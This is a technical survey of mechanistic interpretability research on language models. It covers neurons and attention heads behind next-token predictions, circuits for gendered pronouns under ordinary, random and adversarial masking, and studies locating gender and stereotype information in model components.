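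A neuron that predicts "number" receives input from different attention heads in different phrases. One head is active when the word refers to a ranking, as in "peaked at number one", and another when it refers to an identifier, as in "passport number". The first head must be responding to earlier text, perhaps "peaked at", because "one" comes after the predicted token. In "passport number", the current token is "passport", and the second head could use information from that position alone. If so, it would carry a token contribution rather than a context contribution.

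A neuron for "way" is a better example of context dependence. One of its heads is active on "the" in "all the way" but inactive on "the" in "why things are the way". Since the current token is the same, the difference must come from earlier words. This comparison is like changing "apple" to "lemon" while keeping "picked".

GPT-4's explanations repeatedly missed that some heads were active only when the prompt was repeating an earlier phrase and the neuron's token was about to complete it. For example, a prompt might contain "How many minutes are there" and later "How many minutes are". The explanations instead cited a more complex context or a longer prompt. The active prompts were longer, but often because shortening had to keep both copies of the phrase. Each prompt repeated a different phrase, so the prompts had no words in common that could have pointed to the pattern. A head can therefore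 have a clear role even if GPT-4 explains it poorly.

### How well the explanations predict a head's activity

The mean explanation score was 0.571 when GPT-4 received 10 prompts, 0.575 with 20 and 0.565 with 30. Random guessing would score about 0.5, so the typical explanation was only slightly better than a guess, although some heads scored much higher. The differences between the three scores are too small to show that 20 prompts is best, especially with only 10 test prompts per head.

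It is also unclear what the score measures. Neo and colleagues describe it as the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, which are the shares of active and inactive prompts that GPT-4 labels correctly. But the formula they print is

½ [TP / (TP + FP) + TN / (TN + FN)]

where TP and FP count correct and incorrect "active" labels, and TN and FN count correct and incorrect "inactive" labels. This formula averages predictive values, the shares of GPT-4's "active" and "inactive" labels that are correct. With 10 prompts, the two measures can differ considerably, as these invented results show.

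| Prompts on which the head is active | GPT-4's labels | Average of true rates | Printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | One active prompt found, no false alarms | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 2 of 10 | Both active prompts found, two false alarms | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 8 of 10 | "Active" for every prompt | 0.50 | 0.80 |

In the last row, GPT-4 never answers "inactive", so half of the printed formula is undefined. Neo and colleagues use the other half alone in such cases, which gives a fairly high score to an explanation that distinguishes nothing. This rule suggests they did calculate predictive values, because the true rates are undefined only when all the test prompts belong to one class, and they excluded those cases. A mean of 0.575 is therefore harder to compare with chance than it appears.

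Neo and colleagues also repeated the procedure with 20 random neurons in each of the last five layers. The scores for random neurons had a skew of +0.23, compared with −0.13 for next-token neurons. A negative skew means the longer tail is on the low side, but it doesn't show how high the scores are. They also report that the mean score was above the random baseline in all the GPT-2 and Pythia models they tested, and that the distributions differed significantly.

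### Removing the heads

A head attribution score is a dot product, so a large score does not show that removing the head would make the neuron less active or its token less likely. To test for a causal effect, Neo and colleagues set individual heads to zero and measured the probability of the neuron's token. The probability fell more on prompts where the head was active than on prompts where it was inactive. The p-values were about 10⁻⁵ for GPT-2 Small, 4 × 10⁻¹³ for Medium and 2 × 10⁻²³ for Large.

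The low p-values show that the two groups differ, but the drops were small relative to the original probabilities. Neo and colleagues suggest that other heads may be active in the same contexts, or that backup heads take over when one is missing.

Ablating the head removes its output from the whole model, so the word could become less likely because the head normally promotes it directly or because the head activates other neurons that do. To test the path through the next-token neuron, a researcher could remove the head's contribution from that neuron's input and leave the rest of the model unchanged. If the word still becomes less likely, the head promotes it at least partly through that neuron.

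Even a successful test of this kind would apply only to a neuron's strongest activations, because Neo and colleagues chose only prompts that activate the neuron strongly. They acknowledge this limit. At lower activations, where the neuron's token is often not the most likely one, different heads might matter.

### Later evidence from larger models

Research on newer models supports the general idea that one neuron can promote the same word for different reasons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" because context only scales its fixed output. Their companion study found that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

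The neuron in that study that promotes "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel author also shows why the 2024 score needs adjusting for gated MLPs. Its activation is negative when its gate is open, so it adds its output weights with the sign reversed and promotes the tokens whose dot products with those weights are most negative. Searching for the largest positive dot product would identify the wrong word.

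A neuron's output can also explain why it activates in contexts that seem unrelated. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that appeared to have several other functions. In many of the puzzling examples, the next word was "boat", which the analysis tool had missed because it considered only the preceding text. *NeuronScope* (2026) makes a related criticism of automated explanations, arguing that forcing a single description on a neuron with several distinct patterns produces vague generalisations. Sorting a neuron's prompts by active attention head, as Neo and colleagues did, is one way to describe the patterns separately.

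Tigges and colleagues come closer to testing whether different contexts reach a neuron by different routes. They grouped the activations of neurons in a large Qwen model by circuit, based on which neurons drive each activation and which use the result. Most neurons had either one group, or "mode," or one that mattered far more than the rest. This suggests that only a minority of neurons have several equally important routes. But a mode can cover more than one phrase, and the grouping traces connections between neurons, so two attention heads could still supply context to the same mode.

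The claim about heads therefore rests mainly on the 2024 examples, but better methods exist for testing it. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora and colleagues use gradients to estimate which units matter for a prediction, then set all the others to their average activations and check whether the model still behaves the same way. A similar test for the "number" neuron could replace one head's contribution with its average in both kinds of phrase. If the heads have separate roles, replacing the ranking head's contribution should reduce the neuron's activation before "number" in "number one" but not in "passport number", and replacing the other head's should do the reverse.

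## "Her" or "his" after "The princess lost"

Some predictions combine information from two words. After "The princess lost", the verb makes a pronoun likely, and "princess" makes "her" more likely than "his". Bushnaq and colleagues traced this prediction through a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, which gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Other researchers had already looked for pronoun circuits in GPT-2, but Bushnaq and colleagues used smaller units, which they obtained by decomposing the model's weight matrices.

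It also gives two explanations of the same prediction, one with six of these units and one with 150. The choice between them depends on how strictly one tests whether the rest of the model matters.

### How the method divides up the weights

Each layer has six weight matrices, four for attention and two for the MLP. The method, adversarial parameter decomposition, splits each matrix W into the rank-one subcomponents introduced earlier, plus a small remainder Δ:

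W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Here v_c is the input direction of subcomponent c and u_c is its output direction. For an input vector x, the subcomponent's activation is v_c · x, sometimes scaled by the length of u_c. The 24 matrices started with 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were still in use after training.

In an MLP, a subcomponent of W_in adds to the pre-activations of many neurons, and a subcomponent of W_out takes the activations of many neurons as input.

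Each subcomponent also has a causal importance g, a number from 0 to 1, at each token position. If g is 0, the model should give nearly the same output whether the subcomponent is present, absent or partly present. If g is 1, the subcomponent has to stay. A second neural network predicts these numbers from the model's activations, and training pushes them as low as it can without changing the output much. On average, 205 subcomponents have a nonzero importance at each position.

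To test the importances, Bushnaq and colleagues multiply each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g) r

where r is also between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 keeps its full strength whatever r is, while one with g = 0 has strength r.

| Masking | Choice of r | Effect on a subcomponent with g = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Always 0 | Removes it |
| Random | Any value from 0 to 1, with equal probability | Leaves it at a random strength |
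| Adversarial | An optimiser searches for the most damaging values | Keeps or removes it, whichever does more damage |

The difference matters most when subcomponents cancel. Suppose one raises the logit of "her" by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so both may count as unimportant under ordinary masking. Removing only one changes the logit by 3, so both count as important under adversarial masking.

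*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) relied on random masking. This was too weak for language models, because an optimiser could find masks that made the model's predictions worse than random. The newer method trains with both random and adversarial masks.

The result still only approximates the model. The original model's loss is 2.71, compared with 2.84 under random masking and 2.99 under ordinary masking. Random masking probably does better because it leaves the supposedly unimportant subcomponents at half strength on average, which suggests that together they still do something useful.

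### Feature splitting

Random and adversarial masking should also discourage feature splitting. A matrix might use one subcomponent for a word and another for the topic. As with the blue square, a decomposition could instead use a separate piece for every combination of word and topic, and ordinary masking would still reproduce the output. But random and adversarial masks also switch on pieces for other combinations, many of which respond to the same word or topic, so the output would be too large and point in the wrong direction.

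Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by varying the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the usual number. Each run ended up using between 6,500 and 7,000 of them. In transcoders trained on the same model, the number of features in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

A second test compared output directions, counting two as a match if their cosine similarity was above 0.5. When a transcoder's dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 features, 57.0% of the features in the smaller dictionary had more than one match in the larger one. For an equally large increase in the number of subcomponents, 2.7% of those in the smaller set had more than one match.

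The second comparison is less convincing than it looks, because subcomponents vary a lot between runs. In two runs that differed only in their random starting point, the average similarity between a subcomponent's output direction and its closest match was 0.48. For transcoders with the usual training objective, it was 0.81. Many subcomponents may therefore have no match above 0.5, let alone two. The steady number of subcomponents in use is better evidence against splitting. The low similarity also makes it doubtful that the method recovers a unique set of subcomponents, and Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that many equally good sets may exist.

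Even without much splitting, some subcomponents respond to a token only in certain contexts. Several in the layer-2 MLP respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues changed the output direction of one to promote the letter "o", and the model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. If the subcomponent had responded to every colon, the edit would also have disturbed ordinary punctuation.

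They chose this example because it looked easy. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects. Still, the example shows that token-in-context features don't come only from methods that favour splitting.

### Two paths to "her"

To study a single prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and searched for new importances. This time, the masked model only had to predict "her" after "lost", not reproduce all the model's outputs. With adversarial masking, 150 subcomponents remained. To see how they were connected, the researchers estimated the influence of each source s on each target t:

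A(s → t) = g_s a_s ∂a_t/∂a_s

Here a_s and a_t are activations and g_s is the source's importance. The derivative includes only direct effects, not those that pass through other subcomponents. Transcoder graphs use a similar calculation, but here the derivative has to pass through the model's own neurons, so it has the same limits as MLP linearisation.

The strongest path starts at "princess", where two subcomponents of the layer 0 MLP respond to the word. The second also responds to female names and text about women, though it fires in some unrelated contexts, perhaps scientific ones. In layer 3, attention carries this information from "princess" to "lost", where a subcomponent of the attention output matrix raises the logit of "her". When the researchers removed that subcomponent from the full model, "his" became the top prediction.

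The query and key subcomponents in this path are active on almost every token and make the model attend to the previous one, here "princess", so the attention is not specific to gender. In "The princess of Spain lost", the previous token would be "Spain", so the model would probably need another way to get the gender.

Attention can be more selective elsewhere in the model. In layer 1, a query subcomponent for forms of "to be" interacts with one key subcomponent for "it" and another that responds most strongly to "there". These interactions make "is" attend to those words, so later layers can distinguish "it is" from other uses of "is". The "it is" feature in GELU-1L depends on similar information.

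The second path starts and ends at "lost". Verb-related subcomponents in the layer-0 MLP respond to the word and feed into a subcomponent of W_in in layer 2 that is important mainly on verbs. That subcomponent feeds into one in W_out that promotes pronouns. The evidence for this path is weaker because it comes from attributions and small circuits rather than from removing a subcomponent from the full model.

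The layer-2 MLP therefore helps predict that a pronoun will follow, while attention supplies the pronoun's gender. An MLP also contributes to the gender path, but it acts at "princess" and depends only on that word. Neither path contains an MLP feature that detects the combination of a female subject and a verb. The two paths' contributions can add up in the residual stream, although other subcomponents might combine them in a more complex way.

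It is less clear what kind of pronoun the verb path promotes. Bushnaq and colleagues call it an "object pronoun", and Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, a shorter account of the same work, includes "her" in that category. But "her" is possessive in "lost her crown" and an object in "The king lost her". Both uses share a token, so it is impossible to tell from this prompt which one the path promotes.

English masculine pronouns distinguish the object ("him") from the possessive ("his"), while "her" serves as both. The verb path also appears in the circuit for "his" after "The prince lost", so "object pronoun" is probably too narrow a label. Removing the layer-2 subcomponent and measuring the logits of "him", "his", "them" and "their" would show which forms it promotes.

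### Two uses of "like"

The verb subcomponent of W_in in layer 2 responds to a word's role in the sentence. In "I'd like to do something like this", its activation is 19.1 on the first "like", which is a verb, and 2.9 on the second, which is a preposition. Its causal importance is 1 on the first and 0 on the second. Its activation is also 12.7 on "do", so it is not specific to "like".

The difference between the two activations must come from context. This model uses rotary position embeddings, which act only within attention, so both copies of "like" start as the same vector. By layer 2, their vectors differ because attention has added different information from earlier words, and the earlier MLPs may have processed that information further.

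The activations are better evidence of this than the importances. The network that predicts importance can attend to later tokens, including "to do" after the first "like" and "this" after the second. The language model computes each activation from only the preceding text.

However, the example does not show that the layer-2 MLP itself determines whether "like" is a verb. A W_in subcomponent's activation is a dot product taken before the neurons' nonlinearity, so it is a sum of separate contributions, like a single neuron's pre-activation. Attention may have added evidence against a verb, or an earlier MLP may have combined the word with its context. In either case, the layer-2 subcomponent would be responding to a distinction the model had already made.

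The example also doesn't show that context affects the verb path in the princess prompt. "Lost" can also be an adjective, so a direct test would compare the subcomponent's activation in "The princess lost" and "The princess was lost". If the subcomponent responds specifically to verbs that can take an object, its activation should be lower in the second phrase.

### "His" as the default

After "The prince lost", the model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. Adversarial pruning leaves a circuit of 160 subcomponents. Of the 150 in the circuit for "her", 95 are also in this circuit, at the same token positions. These 95 include the verb path but not the subcomponents that carry femaleness from "princess" to "lost". The two circuits' sizes are not directly comparable, because Bushnaq and colleagues used a weaker penalty on importance for the prince prompt (0.05 instead of 0.09), which tends to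 leave more subcomponents.

With ordinary masking, only six subcomponents remain for each prompt. In the prince circuit, four carry information from "prince" through the layer-0 MLP and layer-3 attention. The other two are in layer 0 and are verb-related. The four on the path from "prince" are less specific to gender than their counterparts in the princess circuit. They fire in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones.

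Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the model predicts a male pronoun by default unless something in the text contradicts it. The best evidence is the removal experiment in the full model, where "his" became the top prediction even though the subject was still "princess". They also ran the princess prompt through the six subcomponents of the prince circuit and again got "his". This is weaker evidence, because the circuit lacks the parts that normally carry the information that the subject is female.

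A default of this kind would resemble the preference for "a" over "an" in the previous section. But two royal nouns are not enough to establish that the model has such a default. Sentences such as "The student lost" and "The neighbour lost" would test what the model predicts when the noun gives little information about gender.

### Why six subcomponents seem to be enough

The six subcomponents in the princess circuit correspond almost exactly to the most important parts of the two paths. They also predict "her" in "The lady lost her crown", so they are not specific to one prompt. The table gives the probability of the correct pronoun under each kind of masking. In the full model, the probabilities are 0.586 for "her" and 0.512 for "his".

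| Circuit | Ordinary | Random | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Her", 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| "Her", 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| "His", 160 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

Under ordinary masking, the six subcomponents predict "her" more confidently than the full model does. This is a warning sign because it means pruning has removed parts of the model that favour other words.

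An invented example can reproduce the main pattern. Suppose six core subcomponents add 2 to the log-odds of "her", a supporting group adds 8, and an opposing group subtracts 10. In the full model, these contributions sum to zero, which gives "her" a probability of 50%.

| Circuit | Ordinary masking | Random masking | Adversarial masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core only | 2 → 88% | 2 + 4 − 5 = 1 → 73% | 2 − 10 = −8 → 0.03% |
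| Core and supporting | 10 → over 99.9% | 10 − 5 = 5 → 99% | 10 − 10 = 0 → 50% |

Ordinary masking removes everything outside the circuit, so the core is enough to predict "her". Random masking leaves about half of the supporting subcomponents outside the circuit and about half of the opposing ones, and these still mostly cancel. Adversarial masking removes the supporting subcomponents and keeps the opposing ones, which outweigh the core. The larger circuit still predicts "her" under adversarial masking because it contains enough support to offset them.

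This would also explain why the 150-part circuit gives "her" a probability of 1.000 under ordinary masking, far above the model's 0.586. The search rewarded a high probability for "her" rather than a match with the full model, so it would tend to drop subcomponents that favour other words. Even the larger circuit may therefore leave out much of what lowers the probability to 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that it is incomplete, citing the fall to 0.443 under adversarial masking.

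Random masking can miss a circuit's failures. Pruning the princess circuit with random masks left 14 subcomponents, but adversarial masking still reduced the probability of "her" to below 0.0005. Random masking does reveal a weakness in the six-part circuit, which gives "her" a probability of only 0.275 when "lady" replaces "princess".

The circuits may differ in size partly because the searches used different settings. The search that found six subcomponents used an importance penalty of 1.0, while the one that found 150 used 0.09. The gap was still large on another prompt where the penalties were closer, which required the model to close an angle bracket after "< u , v". Ordinary masking with a penalty of 0.1 gave a circuit of 14 subcomponents, and adversarial masking with a penalty of 0.05 gave one of 158.

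On the bracket prompt, removing the layer-1 attention output subcomponents at "v" from the full model lowered the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing the circuit's layer-1 attention output subcomponents left the probability near 1.000 under ordinary masking but reduced it to 0.021 under adversarial masking. In this case, only adversarial masking showed how much the prediction depended on that layer.

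### How strict the test should be

Many studies use a weaker standard than adversarial masking. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), for example, a circuit counts as necessary and sufficient if setting all other neurons to their average activations preserves performance on the task and deleting the circuit severely harms it. Setting the other neurons to their averages resembles ordinary masking because it replaces everything outside the circuit at once. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that their adversarial results cast some doubt on the circuits found by most other methods.

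*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* independently supports this concern. It applies a similar pruning method to small models on prompts such as "when leo ran to the beach, he". About ten units were enough to choose between "he" and "she". But pruning also produced a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the next word had to be "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. With about 30 units, the pruned model was over 95% accurate on this task. A circuit can therefore perform a task well even if the original model never performed it.

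Pruning also changed how the model did the pronoun task. In the original model, an attention head attended strongly from the last token to the name. In the pruned model, the same head attended equally to every token, and the circuit worked only because the remaining value units responded almost exclusively to names. Someone studying only the pruned circuit would miss the attention pattern that the original model relied on. These experiments set removed units to zero, which gave smaller circuits than using averages, but averages might have given more faithful ones.

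On the other hand, adversarial masking can reject circuits that seem valid. Superposition causes some interference from computations that the model is not using. Suppose that 400 unused subcomponents each change a logit by 0.05, half of them upward and half downward. Their effects cancel, but an optimiser that keeps only the downward ones lowers the logit by 10. The prediction would then fail even though none of the 400 had a meaningful role.

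Anthropic researchers demonstrated such interference in a trained transformer by measuring how much individual connections affected the loss. Removing the 70% of these connections with the least effect increased the loss by only 0.01.

Bushnaq and colleagues reduce this problem during training by making the optimiser use the same masks on many texts. Masks that exploit accidental interference in one text are unlikely to do much damage in the others. Sharing masks also suits practical uses such as removing a model's knowledge of biology, where the same edit applies to every input, so damage across many inputs matters more than a failure on one carefully chosen sentence.

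The princess experiment has only one prompt, so the masks cannot be shared in this way. Instead, the optimiser chooses masks only for subcomponents that were important somewhere in the model's output for that prompt, and the others receive random masks. This excludes many inactive subcomponents, but the optimiser can still exploit small effects among the rest. The fall from 0.895 to below 0.0005 shows that the six subcomponents are not robust, but not that each of the additional 144 has a distinct role in choosing "her".

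The result also depends on how long the optimiser searches. The attack on the six-part circuit took four steps, the same number as in the search that produced the 150-part circuit. A longer attack might push the larger circuit well below 0.443. For the decomposition as a whole, the divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps but 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but they do not think a decomposition must withstand every possible combination of masks. They have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough.

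Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a different restriction. Activations outside the circuit may change, but only to a combination that some input in a specified range could produce. The circuit's output must stay within a fixed distance of the full model's output for every such combination. They can prove that a circuit meets this standard, but have so far applied their method only to vision models.

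They also show that the smallest circuit depends on what counts as removable. In a simplified version of one of their examples, a network combines three binary values, x₂ and two copies of x₁, using "exclusive or". The copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is always x₂. Removing either copy alone breaks the network, but removing both leaves the output unchanged. A search for the smallest circuit that works would therefore keep only x₂. Under the adversarial standard, all three values matter, because the copies of x₁ cannot be removed independently.

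Both answers can be useful, since the smaller circuit describes a way to compute the output and the larger one includes parts whose removal would change what the network does. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* identifies six ways ablation experiments differ, and the discussion of that work adds that the choice of ablation determines which task a circuit explains. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, choose replacement values that minimise the loss, the opposite of adversarial masking. This produces smaller circuits that perform better, but good performance under favourable replacements cannot rule out the kind of cancellation found in the princess circuit.

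A test between these extremes could keep the six subcomponents at their values for "The princess lost" and take all the others from a different real sentence. Values from "The prince lost" would add evidence for "his", so the circuit might fail because of conflicting information about the subject. Values from "The queen lost" would keep the gender the same and better show whether the six subcomponents can predict "her" without the exact activations around them.

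## Gender and number agreement in other models

In "The princess lost", the word that determines the pronoun's gender is right before the verb. GPT-2 Small continues "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he", even though the name is several words back. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) describe in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* how Mathwin and colleagues traced this prediction with ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm that searches for the connections a prediction depends on.

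ACDC treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. Each node can have an edge to any later node that reads its output from the residual stream. For this prompt, the name, "is", the noun and the two tokens of "isn't" each had their own nodes, while the other positions shared nodes.

The algorithm also needs prompts without a gendered name, such as "That person is a really great friend, isn't". It starts at the output and works backwards, replacing the signal on one edge at a time with the signal from the second prompt. It deletes the edge permanently if

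D(H without the edge) − D(H) < τ

Here H is the graph that remains so far, and D(H) measures how much its predictions differ from the full model's. The threshold τ was 0.05, and a higher threshold would leave fewer edges.

### From the name to "is" to the pronoun

MLPs 3 and 5, counting layers from zero, are important at the name's position. The current token is the name, so these MLPs could compute its gender mostly from the token contribution. Head 3 in layer 4 and head 0 in layer 6 then attend from "is" to the name and move the gender information to "is". Only the layer-6 head comes late enough to use the output of MLP 5.

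MLP 7 at "is" has more incoming edges than any other node in the graph. Since "is" is the same token whether the friend is Dave or Sarah, anything this MLP computes about gender must depend on context. Head 7 in layer 9 and head 9 in layer 10 attend from the end of the prompt to "is". MLPs 10 and 11 have the largest direct effects on the output.

The model therefore moves the gender information in two steps, through a word that has no gender of its own. Conmy and colleagues see this as early evidence of a more general pattern in which models collect information about earlier words at an intermediate token. Mathwin and colleagues confirmed that the heads attend to these positions in a normal run and tested the route through "is" with further patching experiments.

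The graph shows that MLP 7 matters but not what it computes. Its many incoming edges could mean that it combines several pieces of evidence or that it passes on the same evidence from several sources. The choice of comparison prompt also matters, because "Dave" is both male and a name, while "that person" is neither. Some of the nodes may only respond to the presence of a name. Comparing "Dave" with "Sarah" would isolate gender better.

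ACDC can also miss redundant connections. Conmy and colleagues demonstrated this with a small transformer whose MLP computes

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

where x and y are the outputs of two attention heads. The result is 1 if either head outputs 1. When both do, removing x changes nothing, so ACDC deletes that edge and keeps only y. Gender is a likely place for this kind of error because a text often marks it more than once.

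### Tracing "she" minus "he" back through a model

Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) developed observable propagation to find out what information passes along such a route. An observable is a weighted sum of logits, such as the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he". The matrix that produces the logits has a vector for each token, and subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives a direction d in the final residual stream. Ignoring normalisation, the dot product of the stream with d is the logit difference.

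Each position that an attention head attends to affects the logit difference in proportion to

(x W_OV) · d = x · (W_OV d)

The right-hand side gives a new direction, W_OV d, in the head's input. An input with a large component along this direction favours "she". The same step applies to an earlier head that feeds into this one. Dunefsky and Cohan treat the attention weights as fixed, and at an MLP they use the gradient at a chosen input. This is the same approximation as the MLP linearisation used for feature 4958, and it has the same limits.

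Normalisation was less of a problem than it had been for features in GELU-1L. Including it in the gradient barely changed the directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998. Dunefsky and Cohan also prove that, for a random direction in a space of n dimensions, the expected change in angle is less than

2 arccos √(1 − 1/(n − 1))

This comes to about 2.5 degrees for their model, GPT-Neo-1.3B, which has 2,048 dimensions. The gradient of the normalisation step removes the part of a direction that lies along the input. That part is very small for a random direction, but it may be much larger for a direction calculated at an input that strongly activates a feature. This could explain why the earlier results depended on how the researchers handled normalisation.

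Dunefsky and Cohan compared the directions for "she" minus "he" with those for "her" minus "him". To predict how strongly an input would favour "her" from how strongly it favours "she", they used the coupling coefficient

C = (y₁ · y₂) / |y₁|²

where y₁ is the direction for subject pronouns and y₂ the direction for object pronouns. They then measured both dot products on about a million tokens of ordinary text and fitted a line to the results.

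| Attention head | Cosine similarity | Predicted slope | Measured slope | r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 17, head 14 | 0.988 | 0.712 | 0.769 | 0.957 |
| Layer 15, head 13 | 0.982 | 0.801 | 0.800 | 0.952 |
| Layer 13, head 11 | 0.935 | 0.748 | 0.763 | 0.819 |

Patching these three heads also had large effects on both kinds of pronoun. The model thus seems to use nearly the same gender information for "she" and "her", and a separate signal would have to determine the grammatical form. This fits the princess circuit, where gender and the need for a pronoun came from different words.

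High similarity is less informative if the two output directions were already almost parallel before any tracing. The length of a direction also does not reliably indicate a head's importance. Head 11 in layer 18 had the longest direction for "she" minus "he" but little effect, possibly because it seldom attends to the name.

Dunefsky and Cohan then replaced the pronouns with occupations. Their observable added the logits of "nurse", "teacher" and "secretary" and subtracted those of "programmer", "engineer" and "doctor". They traced this observable back to the name in prompts such as "My friend [name] is an excellent". At the MLP in layer 1, the resulting direction had a cosine similarity of 0.977 with the direction for "she" minus "he".

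On 600 prompts, a closely related direction one step later accounted for 88% of the variance in the model's preference between the two groups of occupations. In ordinary text, the tokens that scored highest along this direction were mostly female names, and the lowest-scoring tokens included "husband", "brother" and "son". The model therefore uses much the same information to guess an occupation as to choose a pronoun, although a name can justify only the choice of pronoun.

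### Several gender cues in one text

A biography may reveal its subject's gender through a first name, a word like "actress" and several pronouns. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi, 2024) tests which of these cues models rely on when predicting the last pronoun. Using Wikipedia biographies with two to six cues, it compares GPT-2 with BERT, which fills in a hidden word using the text on both sides.

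In the original texts, all the cues agree. To create a conflict, Amirzadeh and colleagues made a second version with every cue switched to the opposite gender. They then ran the original text but replaced one cue's value vector, the vector from which attention heads take information, with the one from the switched version. The cue's importance is

p − p_patched

where p is the probability of the correct pronoun in the normal run. The attention weights in the patched layer stay the same, so this measures the effect of the information at the cue and not of attending elsewhere.

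BERT relied most on the first cue. GPT-2 relied more on later ones, except in texts with only two cues, the person's first and last names. In those texts the first name mattered more, as expected, since surnames rarely indicate gender in English. A separate measure of how much each cue contributes to the model's representation of the pronoun showed a similar contrast, which remained when the researchers replaced the names with "he" or "she".

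The effects were small, at most a few percentage points for GPT-2, partly because the researchers patched only one layer at a time. The cues at other positions, and the same cue in other layers, still carried the original gender.

GPT-2 may favor later cues because their vectors contain information from earlier words, rather than because it gives the later words themselves more weight. Attention in GPT-2 only uses the current and earlier positions, so the vector at a late "his" can already contain gender information from the name and every pronoun before it. In the switched text, all of these words would contribute the opposite gender to that vector. The result for MLP 7 at "is" suggests that GPT-2 collects gender information in this way. A text in which only the last cue disagrees would separate the two explanations, because the vector at that cue would contain conflicting evidence.

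### Factual gender and stereotypes

Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, tested whether Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B use different components for factual and stereotyped gender. For example, the meaning of "woman" justifies "she" as the next word in "The woman is nice, isn't", but only a stereotype justifies it in "The nurse is nice, isn't".

They first searched for the smallest circuits that recovered at least 80% of the models' performance on each type of prompt. In Llama, the circuit for stating someone's gender from a stereotype fully recovered performance when the prompt instead contained "he" or "she". Circuits for gendered nouns also worked well on stereotypes. Some of this overlap may come from the similar wording of the prompts, since circuits transferred somewhat better between tasks that asked for the same kind of answer.

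To find individual neurons, Veloso and Schütze used integrated gradients. For a neuron with activation a, the score is approximately

(a / m) Σ_(k = 1…m) ∂P/∂w, evaluated at w = (k / m) a

Here P is the probability of the expected word, w is the neuron's activation as it rises from zero to a, and m is the number of steps, 20. Averaging the gradient over these steps avoids relying on a single point, where the gradient may be unusually small or large.

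Veloso and Schütze selected the 50 neurons with the highest scores on stereotyped prompts and set them to zero. The table shows the results for Llama. The first three rows give each answer's share of the three answers' combined probability.

| Measure | Stereotyped prompts | Factual prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gender | 67.7% → 47.0% | 91.5% → 79.9% |
| Opposite gender | 28.9% → 23.8% | 7.2% → 12.4% |
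| Neutral word ("they" or "person") | 3.4% → 29.2% | 1.3% → 7.8% |
| Gap between masculine and feminine probabilities | 21.8 → 7.5 points | 43.8 → 18.0 points |

Ablating neurons selected for stereotypes alone reduced the gap by 66% on stereotyped prompts and by 59% on factual ones. Zeroing random neurons had no significant effect. Zeroing only the neurons that scored highly for stereotypes but not for factual gender had less effect than the main ablation and did not change the models' final answers. The important neurons therefore mostly contribute to both kinds of prediction.

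One such neuron, in Olmo's last layer, has output weights that favour words such as "spokesman" and "handsome" over "she", "her" and "woman". It contributes to pronoun predictions whether the gender cue is a name, a gendered noun or a stereotype. A neuron this close to the output may affect the choice of pronoun without encoding which kind of cue was present. "Woman" and "nurse" could therefore share this neuron and still rely on separate earlier components, though the overlap between their whole circuits makes complete separation unlikely.

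Besides selecting a gender, some of these neurons also seem to help predict that a pronoun comes next, which a separate path does in the princess circuit. When Veloso and Schütze zeroed the top five neurons in Olmo on stereotyped pronoun prompts, the number of personal pronouns among the model's ten most likely tokens fell from 308 to 130, while the number of base verb forms rose from 232 to 344.

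The unmodified models also favour masculine pronouns. Llama gives "she" an average probability of 0.15 after stereotypically feminine subjects, but gives "he" 0.55 after stereotypically masculine ones. The gap is much smaller for gendered nouns, with 0.55 for "she" and 0.66 for "he". This fits a masculine default, although the two lists of stereotyped subjects contain different words and may differ in how strong the stereotypes are.

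### Early or late layers

The two neurons that Veloso and Schütze give as examples are in Olmo's last layer and in layer 23 of Llama's 32. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) reports gender neurons mainly in the first one to three layers. That study used sentences with feminine, masculine and neutral wording, and tested Qwen2.5-7B and the chat version of the same Llama model.

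The difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the neurons. You et al. compared each neuron's activations on text of one gender with its activations on the other two. Their score combines two measures. The first is the difference in average activation, relative to its spread and to the average for the other genders, and the second is the difference in how often the activation is positive. A neuron that detects the word "actress" or "she" would score well, and such token detectors are common in early layers. Integrated gradients instead select neurons by their effect on the predicted word.

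But the choice of activation measure also matters. You and colleagues tried two existing methods, one based on the entropy measure that other researchers used to find language neurons. With both, they tended to find more neurons in later layers. Gender is therefore not located in the early or late layers alone. Measuring early activations shows where the model recognises gendered words, while measuring late effects shows where it produces them.

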